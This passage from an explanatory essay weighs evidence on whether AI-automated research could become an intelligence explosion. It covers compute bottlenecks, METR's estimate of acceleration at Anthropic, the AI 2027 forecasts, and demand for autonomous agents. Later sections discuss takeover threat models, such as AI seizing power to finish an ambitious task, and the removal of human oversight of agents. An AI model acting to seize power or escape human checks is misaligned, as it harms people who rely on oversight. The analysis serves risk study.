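Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough extra labour can make up for a fixed amount of compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, and adding labour eventually achieves almost nothing unless compute grows too.

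Whitfill and Wu work out what each possibility implies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires only that *r* be above 1, as before. If it is exactly 1, they get the reduced *r* that Ho and Whitfill use. If it is below 1, research effort cannot grow beyond a limit, and an explosion requires ideas to get *easier* to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because a fixed team of humans could then have set off an explosion without AI.

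They tried to measure the elasticity in two ways, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Both ways compared the price of labour relative to compute with the amounts of each that the labs used.

One version measures compute as raw processing. As compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the period, labs spent a larger share of their budgets on it, which implies that they were treating the two as substitutes. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so compute would not prevent an explosion.

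The other version counts near-frontier experiments, meaning tests about as large as the training runs for the best models. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training runs use a hundred times as much of it, an experiment at the frontier costs ten times as much. Whitfill and Wu find that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if researchers were of little use without them. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

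Thus the same spending records support opposite conclusions, depending on whether the compute needed per experiment is fixed or grows with the largest models. If it grows, more efficient software doesn't remove the bottleneck. It reduces the compute a given experiment needs, but it also lets the company train a better model on the same hardware, so an experiment at the new frontier takes as large a share of that hardware as before.

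The evidence for either version is thin. Whitfill and Wu have only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had to assume that every lab always spent a third as much compute on research as on training, because they had that ratio only for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is a particular problem for the estimate of −0.10, because it fixes the number of frontier experiments a lab can run. The data could therefore hardly have shown labs replacing experiments with staff.

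Future progress depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what works at large scale. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model as a multiplier. If results from experiments a thousandth of the frontier size carry over, the same compute allows a thousand times as many useful experiments. A constant multiplier doesn't change their conditions for an explosion, but one that kept rising as AI researchers improved could loosen the compute constraint.

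Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. But small models don't reveal the value of some of the most important advances. The Transformer, for example, gives much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithms that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. If this remains true, a large AI workforce would produce many promising ideas and then have to wait for the compute to test them.

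Even with a hard ceiling, the speedup could be very large. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a formula in which labour and compute are mild complements, with an elasticity of about 0.83. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster, so four months at that pace would produce ten years of progress. But with equal weights on labour and compute, an elasticity of 0.5 would lower the ceiling to twofold. No one has measured the elasticity well enough to tell these cases apart.

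### Data, training time and duplicated effort

AI also needs data to learn from. Chan and colleagues say the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are. Reinforcement learning avoids these problems in programming and mathematics, because models learn from their own attempts. It also suits AI research fairly well, but in biology an AI may have to wait for cells to grow. A software intelligence explosion might therefore produce AI that is extraordinarily good at AI research long before it produced AI that is as good at biology or military command.

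Another constraint is that training a new model can take three months or more. If progress becomes ten times faster, a company can't spend three months on each generation without losing most of the benefit. It can instead keep improving an existing model, or use some of its efficiency gains to finish training sooner. Forethought modelled the second option by assuming that training time has to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. Roughly one in every six doublings of software efficiency then goes towards shorter training. This hardly changes the model's results, and the estimated chance of more than three years of progress within one year stays just under 60%. Chan and colleagues are more cautious and say that nobody has direct evidence on how far companies could shorten training.

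Researchers can also do only so much work in parallel, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and two teams may spend a week testing the same idea. The standard formula represents this with *λ*, but it still allows progress to become arbitrarily fast as researchers are added. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments. Economists have tested the formula on whole economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. An AI company could multiply its research workforce a thousandfold, and there is little reason to expect the formula to remain accurate so far outside the conditions economists have tested.

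### Why AI has to become both cheaper and more capable

Full automation is a strong assumption, since AI might do most research tasks and still leave some to people. Even with full automation, treating research effort as a single number implies that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that on this view some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Radford. In his model, AI improves research through both *capability*, the share of research tasks it can do at all, and *efficiency*, how much work it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Humans do the remaining tasks, and research needs every task done.

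If efficiency improves quickly but capability does not, the tasks that only humans can do limit progress. If tasks can't replace one another at all, the ceiling is the tenfold one described in the previous section for 90% automation. Tadepalli allows some substitution between tasks, with an elasticity of 0.61, so a lab can partly make up for scarce human work with plentiful AI work. This raises the ceiling to about 370 times what humans could do alone. It rises further only when AI learns to do more of the tasks.

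Suppose capability improves quickly but efficiency does not. The company has a fixed number of chips, and each chip still supports the same number of AI researchers, so automating more tasks spreads this workforce more thinly. If the chips can do the work of 10,000 people, total research effort cannot exceed that of the human staff plus 10,000 more, however versatile the AI becomes. With a workforce of fixed size, progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

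In this model, an explosion therefore occurs if and only if two kinds of returns both exceed 1. *Efficiency returns* are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, a version of *r* based mainly on the cost of running AI. *Capability returns* are the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles for the same doubling of effort.

To estimate efficiency returns, Tadepalli pools four measurements of how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. The pooled estimate is a fall of about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.92 in natural logarithms. Research staff at frontier labs has grown about 2.4-fold a year, or 0.86 in natural logarithms. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07, which is barely enough for an explosion.

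He estimates capability returns using METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software rather than compute. He calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work still done by humans. This gives capability returns of 3.45, well above what an explosion requires.

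When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. Only the capability return did in another 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. He thinks a more robust result is that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of simulations. Explosions occurred in none of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest. If efficiency is the tighter constraint, the most useful thing to measure is how fast AI is getting cheaper to run at a given level of performance.

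The capability estimate may be too high, because METR chose its tasks to test AI, and their lengths may not match those of the tasks in a lab's real work. Anthropic's figures provide a rough check. The share of its research and development that needed more than high-level human supervision fell from 99% in March 2026 to 74% in August. Replacing the METR trend with that rate of decline in Tadepalli's formula gives capability returns of slightly under 1. Five months of data from one company aren't conclusive, and staff may have delegated less than the AI could do, but capability could be a much tighter constraint than the estimate of 3.45 implies.

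Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments, so it doesn't test whether a shortage of compute would limit progress, which Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. Some tasks in the model always require humans, so research is never fully automated. If AI became much better than any human at choosing research directions, the model would count only the added efficiency at that task. This could understate the effect, since good decisions by a project's leaders also make better use of everyone else's time.

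### How far an explosion could go

Every estimate of *r* comes from years in which compute grew rapidly alongside research effort. If larger computers made some of the software gains possible, crediting those gains to staff alone overestimates *r*. Tadepalli, for example, divides by the growth of staff alone and gets efficiency returns of 1.07. Dividing by Ho and Whitfill's combined figure for staff and compute lowers them to 0.8.

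One of the measurements he pools suggests that the bias could be much larger. It attributes all but about 2.6-fold of a roughly 7,000-fold gain in the efficiency of language models between 2012 and 2023 to changes whose benefit grows with scale. A company with fixed hardware could still gain more than 2.6-fold, since its hardware would already be enormous and it could look for methods that work well at that size. But it would lose the new opportunities that each larger generation of hardware has brought.

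Other errors go in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, such as better ways for AI to use tools. Chan and colleagues add that perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace one genius. If so, improvements in AI's ability are worth more than the formula assumes. Experiments could narrow this uncertainty. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and measuring how much software progress each group makes. They concede that testing whether new methods work at frontier scale would take a frontier-sized training run, which few organisations can afford.

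If *r* starts above 1, it can't stay there forever, because expert thinking needs some minimum amount of computation. Forethought guesses that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient after full automation before reaching its limits. It starts from an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 calculations in a lifetime of learning, and assumes that training the first AI able to automate research takes about 10,000 times as many, so matching the brain would be a 10,000-fold gain. Forethought expects considerable further gains, partly because people see little data for the size of their brains and spend most of their lives learning things irrelevant to their work. It admits that much of this is guesswork and that the gains would far exceed any on record. The largest it cites is about a hundredfold improvement in three years.

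Acceleration would stop well before software reached these limits. Forethought assumes that *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches them, so a value that starts at 1.2 drops below 1 about a sixth of the way there. Progress would then slow but remain very fast. Forethought cites one estimate that six years' worth of progress could turn 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top expert, into 30 million that are far better and think four times as fast.

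An AI workforce like that might be able to overpower humanity, but the growth model doesn't establish this, because *A* can rise without AI becoming any smarter. In one of the two versions Chan and colleagues derive, every software improvement reduces the computing power needed to run the same AI. The mathematics of the explosion is unchanged, but the company ends up with an enormous number of AIs that are no more capable than the first one. Ho and Whitfill remark that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Copies of an AI that matches top researchers would matter far more, but they would still have only that AI's skills at strategy, persuasion or hacking.

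## How much AI has accelerated AI research so far

No company has automated all of its AI research, so nobody can yet observe the feedback loop at full strength. But AI has done a growing share of this research since early 2025. If AI helps as much as its developers think, their models should by now be improving faster than before.

Reported gains range from less than twofold to twelvefold, largely because the reports measure different things. Some count the code that a company's staff produce. Others estimate how much more useful work a researcher gets done in a day with AI than without it. Very few measure how fast the company's models improve, which is what matters for self-acceleration. A large gain in code can lead to only a small gain in how fast models improve, because code is only part of research and research is only part of what makes models better.

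### From eight times the code to slightly faster progress

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The same document also gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which would make the increase slightly larger because output had begun to climb in 2025. The company says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code but not its quality.

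METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) worked out what the eightfold figure implies for a researcher's output. He assumes that researchers used to split their time equally between coding and other work, such as planning experiments and reading results. In the simplest economic formula for combining two kinds of work, output is then the square root of the amount of code times the square root of the amount of other work. If AI multiplies code by eight and helps with nothing else, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa found that this result hardly changes if coding can replace other work more or less easily than the formula assumes.

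The calculation treats a line of AI-written code as equal to a line an engineer typed by hand, though the two probably aren't equal. In METR's early 2025 trial, open-source programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83. Dividing by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code and about 2.1 times the output.

People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write themselves. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors at Anthropic a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would presumably never have assigned an engineer to this for that long, so the fixes were worth much less to it than four years of an engineer's time. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush objected that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy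 and much of it has very little value, the real increase in code might be about 2.5-fold. Kwa's formula would then give only 1.6 times the output. Kwa still thinks the true figure is probably above two, and his estimate leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding.

When researchers become more productive, software progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because they also need compute for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research models the speed of software progress as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour rises 2.1-fold and compute for experiments stays the same, software progress goes 1.5 times as fast.

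Models also improve because companies train them on more hardware. Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that software progress would have to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast for models to improve twice as fast overall. By the same proportions, if software progress were 1.5 times as fast as before, models would improve about 1.3 times as fast. A company could therefore produce eight times as much code while its models improve only about 30% faster.

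### Researchers' estimates of their own output

Surveys of researchers avoid the problem of counting lines of code, but people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower.

Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been doing anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the claim means Anthropic would be just as happy to have no AI and technical staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research considered a gain of that size very unlikely.

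Controlled studies have a different problem now that programmers rely on AI. In a later study by METR (2026), 30% to 50% of the developers said they were withholding some tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. This excluded many of the tasks where AI helps most, so METR thinks the study probably underestimated the benefit.

Anthropic also used a staff survey as evidence in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument and found that the survey results provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence. It also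 objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR later looked for such a speedup directly. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half people full time. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thinks the true multiple could easily be closer to 1.3 or 3.

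The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

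Some of the acceleration may also come from a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a jump when Mythos arrived, with no other change in pace, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with those models included and found that a jump at Mythos fits well if progress also became 1.63 times as fast. Such a jump would still be real progress, but Anthropic couldn't expect to repeat it every year.

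METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other AI developers, so the public can't check it. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The public estimates alone are fairly good evidence that progress has accelerated, since even the lowest is above 1, but they are much weaker evidence that its pace has doubled.

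The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In the public version of a report in August, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where it called a factor above 2 plausible but thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

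METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic has since told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold.

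### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure.

If AI caused most of a doubling in the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more productive. Cotra estimates how much by running the earlier calculation in reverse. Since both the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain, she supposes that AI has made software progress two to three times as fast. With labour and compute about equally important to research, this requires a four- to ninefold gain in labour. Faster research also makes new ideas harder to find sooner, so she guesses that the gain must now be about tenfold. Anthropic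 staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the spring's code output, which implied that researchers were getting only two or three times as much done. Their productivity may have risen several-fold in about half a year, since AI also took over a much larger share of Anthropic's research work in those months. If productivity didn't rise that much, something besides AI assistance must explain part of the doubling.

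Extra compute for experiments may explain some of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reasons that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute to match. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the speed of software progress takes 3.5 times the labour if compute for experiments stays the same, but only twice if that compute also doubles. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the matter, because a company can increase its compute for experiments separately.

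Anthropic may also have benefited late from an advance that OpenAI made earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same factor, but only in late 2025. Both companies may therefore have had the same one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning. This fits METR's view that factors other than AI assistance mattered in late 2025, but METR also saw private evidence that AI now causes most of the speedup. If AI assistance is the main cause, OpenAI should speed up a second time, because its researchers also rely heavily on agents.

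### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes AI taking over AI research and soon becoming superintelligent. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) compared METR's findings with the scenario. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. They conclude that this puts AI's effect on research five months ahead of the scenario. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4 and the same 80%, AI alone would have made progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

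The group's forecasts had already been getting shorter. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because of faster growth in METR's time horizons and the quality of Claude Opus 4.6. The automated coder milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By August the group had come to favour a method that estimates how much AI speeds up software engineers and extrapolates that trend (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). This shortened their forecasts only slightly.

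METR's assessment changed the group's forecasts much more. The forecasters define a "superhuman AI researcher" roughly as AI that a company would rather rely on entirely than have the best human team in the world working without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All of the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They changed their forecast within a week of a report on a single company, and most of that report's best evidence is secret. METR's estimate was also a surprise outside the group. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% this year.

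### Whether the speedup will feed itself

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), however, in *Updates from METR report*, sees METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

Davidson examines each step of the feedback loop separately. He thinks METR's findings strongly support the claim that better models provide more research labour, because a moderate improvement in the models seems to have added a lot of it. The findings also count against the view that researchers can achieve almost nothing extra without more compute, though compute could still become a bottleneck later. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic also increased its compute for experiments, the evidence against an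 early bottleneck is weaker.

A one-off gain in productivity would not keep progress at double speed for long. Suppose AI had doubled the speed of software progress in October 2025 and then stopped improving, while staff and compute kept growing as before. Ideas would become harder to find, and within a year the speed would fall to about 1.2 times its old level, according to the formula from the previous section with *β* at about 1 and software efficiency previously tripling each year. So if AI caused most of Anthropic's doubling and the new pace has lasted, AI's contribution must have kept growing.

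That growth doesn't show that the loop could sustain itself. Anthropic's models became more useful partly because the company trained them on more hardware, and AI will help more as long as there are research tasks left for it to take over. The same doubling could have happened with *r* at 0.8, which is too low for progress to keep accelerating after full automation on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson expects that full automation would make AI progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration, and he doesn't think society could cope with that.

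## Whether economic demand favours autonomous agents with long-term goals

Faster research would give companies more capable AI, but it wouldn't settle what kind of AI they build. They could put the same advances into a better translation service, which stops at the end of the text, or into a system that runs a business for years. According to the third bridging premise, economic demand leads companies to build autonomous agents with long-term goals. The premise combines three claims:

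1. Buyers want AI to do longer tasks with less supervision.
2. Training AI for such tasks produces systems that plan.
3. Systems that plan within a task end up with goals that persist across tasks.

Plenty of evidence shows that buyers want AI to do longer tasks unsupervised, but this is not evidence that they want it to have persistent goals. An AI that spends two weeks converting a large program into another language has to plan, recover from mistakes and keep track of its progress. Once it finishes, it may have no aim left, and the next customer can give it an unrelated job. It can do the conversion well without the continuing concerns a human contractor would have, such as rent and a career.

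A weaker version of this premise is enough for a risk argument in which someone orders an AI to take over. The AI then needs only enough persistence to carry out a plan over many months. Goals that persist across tasks matter mainly if nobody orders the takeover, and even then an AI might seize power to finish a single very ambitious task.

### The case for agents

In the early 2010s, Karnofsky proposed that advanced AI could remain a *tool*. His example was Google Maps, which scores routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Most software keeps the calculation separate from the action, so Karnofsky thought developers could leave the action to people and still get extraordinarily useful AI.

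In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen replies that agents will beat tools in the market. People ask for directions because they want to reach their destination, and investors want money more than excellent advice about shares. Human approval also takes time. If a person's checks account for half the time a trading algorithm takes to make a decision, the firm can't more than double its speed without removing the person.

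Human approval can even make results worse. In "advanced chess", where people compete with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, weaker players won by choosing among moves that programs suggested. According to Gwern, human mistakes, sometimes just misclicks, increasingly decided games from around 2007, and people now mostly prepare openings for the programs. But chess is an unusually good case for removing people because the objective never changes and every game has a clear result, whereas someone who runs a company also has to decide what the company should try to do.

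Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because an AI learns better if it can choose which data to study, how long to compute and what experiments to run. An agent can always decline to act, so with enough data the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. But much of the agency in this argument is very limited. Gwern's examples include attention, a mechanism that lets a neural network give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input. Modern translation systems use attention, but it doesn't give them plans for the outside world. An AI that picks its own training examples has more agency, but its goals need not last beyond training.

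Carlsmith is more cautious and puts most weight on the usefulness of planning. Selling a product, running an experiment and winning a war all involve predicting what different actions would lead to and choosing between them. An AI that couldn't do this would be severely limited. Businesses and armies would also want an AI that understands which forms of power are available and how to use them.

Companies might end up with AI systems that plan even if they didn't want planning for its own sake. The cheapest way to automate many jobs could be to train one general planner and adapt it to each job, especially where training data is scarce. Carlsmith compares this to a world in which flammable wood makes the cheapest tables, so manufacturers have an incentive to use it even though customers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. Planning might also develop by accident in a system trained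 only to predict text.

Carlsmith also gives reasons for doubt. One is that people have often wrongly predicted that AI would need the abilities humans use for a task. Writing complex code once seemed to require high-level planning, but in 2021 he couldn't tell whether the language models that wrote code were doing any. The evidence for planning is stronger now, because an agent probably couldn't finish a task that takes a person a working week without making and revising plans.

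However, Carlsmith's argument doesn't show that companies will want systems with persistent goals. By his definition, a planner's objectives need not be long-term or stay the same from one situation to another, and it may have objectives only while it is working on a task. He counts some self-driving cars as planners, and they presumably have no objectives between trips. Even if his argument is right, companies might want only systems that plan for as long as a job lasts.

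### Bounded services

Drexler argues that the AI services described earlier could give customers everything a general agent would. People value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft. If developers can quickly produce a service for any task, they have little reason to build one system that does everything.

He applies this to an example from the literature on AI risk, in which someone tells a superintelligent agent to cure cancer and it kidnaps people to experiment on. In Drexler's version, separate systems would model cells, design experiments, criticise proposals and help allocate money, and people would decide which clinical trials to run. The law already requires human oversight of much of this work, so an agent that could work without oversight would have little commercial advantage.

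Drexler also expects efficiency to keep services on task. Any computation that a translation system spends on something else is waste, so strong optimisation tends to remove it, leaving such components "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This argument is persuasive for a translator or a protein classifier, but less so for a service that plans a company's strategy, because its task would include reasoning about rivals, resources and influence.

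Drexler accepts that the need for speed will push people out of tactical decisions, as in missile defence and high-frequency trading. For strategic decisions, he points out that an AI able to make excellent choices could equally offer excellent options, and a leader in a hurry could choose one in seconds. Judging by advanced chess, the leader's choice might eventually add only mistakes. But Drexler thinks removing the leader would gain little, and the AI might still choose something its owners didn't want. He also expects senior people to keep their authority unless someone forces them out.

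In *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, Drexler doesn't expect AI to acquire an animal's drives by default. Evolution selected organisms for survival and reproduction, so self-preservation underlies everything they do. AI developers select systems for performance on the tasks they care about, which don't include the system's own survival. Drexler compares this with the breeding of dogs and cattle, which made them more useful to people and less fit for the wild. He grants that AI will need lasting knowledge and skills for complex work, but says many temporary copies can share these without any copy having a drive to preserve itself. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry draws a similar distinction between the standing drives of animals and the narrow goals of software, and remarks that language models do nothing unless someone prompts them.

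This is a good reason not to expect a survival instinct by default, but weak evidence about what companies will build. Drexler says he needs to show only that some designs keep highly capable AI under control, whereas his opponents have to show that all sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous. That is fair when the question is whether safe AI is possible, but predicting what demand favours also requires knowing whether the safe designs sell at least as well as the others. Drexler wrote in 2019 that someone would probably build general agents unless others actively prevented it, because so many people dream of building them.

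### Putting the services together

Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), agrees with Drexler that AI services could replace people at most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system surpasses humans at nearly everything. But he doubts that the services would remain separate. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it. He couldn't see how a service for understanding ideas would pass such an impression to a service for writing essays. If many services need the same mental abilities, it may also be cheaper to build one system that has them all.

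The development of AI since then partly supports both Ngo and Drexler. One language model can now translate, write code and draft contracts, which fits Ngo's argument. But companies mostly rent that model by the task and run a fresh copy each time, which is much closer to what Drexler described.

Even separate services need something to combine them. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's planning. One system proposes plans and another predicts their effect on earnings. A third estimates whether a panel of human judges would consider them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into jobs for other systems. Together they plan to maximise the company's earnings, although no single system is trying to do so. Ngo adds that if a component that assigned the work had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to achieve them. He thinks this component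 would need broad knowledge of the world and very long training episodes, so it would be harder to keep narrow than a translation system.

A combined system is still easier to supervise than a single opaque agent, because people can inspect the plans that pass between its parts or do one of the parts' jobs themselves. Carlsmith sees this as a possible safeguard, but expects pressure to remove people as the other parts get faster. Even if people stay involved, they provide no safeguard if they approve everything without checking it.

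Ngo predicts that companies will drop a chief executive who can't improve on the AI's advice, and may then give the whole system an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. He reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. Both therefore see a commercial route to long-term goals, in which the owners supply the goal.

### How much autonomy customers give agents

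The best public data on how people supervise agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude worked for a median of about 45 seconds between a user's message and its next stop. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth even when Anthropic released new models, so better models were probably not the only cause, and users may also have come to trust the agent with more work.

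New users let Claude act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for problems. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

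People want to delegate longer pieces of work, but they still mostly decide what the work is. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than a hundred. The percentages are approximate because Claude classified the decisions. Anthropic left out sessions that run without a person present, which are a substantial share of use and probably the ones where agents have the most autonomy.

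Agent use is still concentrated in software engineering, which accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's service for outside developers. Customer service, sales, finance and online commerce each made up a few per cent at most. Programmers can test an agent's work automatically and undo most of its mistakes, so their willingness to delegate doesn't show that a hospital or a bank would do the same.

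Automatic tests matter more as jobs get larger, because people can check less of the work themselves. If an agent rewrote a 500,000-line program in ten days, an engineer working ten hours a day would have to read about 83 lines a minute to keep up. Supervision would therefore have to depend almost entirely on tests.

Newer products make agents run more continuously. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes coding agents that work in the background or on a schedule. At the most autonomous end, a coordinating system keeps taking jobs from a company's backlog, and people step in only when something fails. Boudry's observation that language models sit idle until someone asks them something matters less here, because a busy company's backlog always has more jobs. But the company's staff can still change or empty the backlog.

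### Demand for limits

Buyers also have a reason to keep tasks short. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake in each hour of work and never notices its own errors. The chance of at least one serious mistake is about 10% in a ten-hour task and 63% in a hundred-hour task. Splitting the work into short pieces and having someone check each one limits how far a mistake spreads.

How often a firm checks an agent's work depends on how much mistakes cost. If a check costs $50 of an employee's time and the agent makes a serious error in one job out of a hundred, checking every job pays only if the error would cost more than $5,000. Firms are therefore likely to leave agents alone on work where mistakes are cheap and reversible, and supervise them where an error could bring a lawsuit or a large loss. Anthropic's data fits this fairly well. About 80% of agents' actions came from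 systems with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, human involvement was less common for the most complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%), perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps.

Security is another reason for limits, because an agent with access to a company's systems can do a lot of damage if it errs or an attacker takes control of it. A cautious firm would restrict what the agent can reach, log its actions and make sure someone can stop it mid-task. Claude Code's default settings go further and require the user to approve each action, though experienced users often switch this off.

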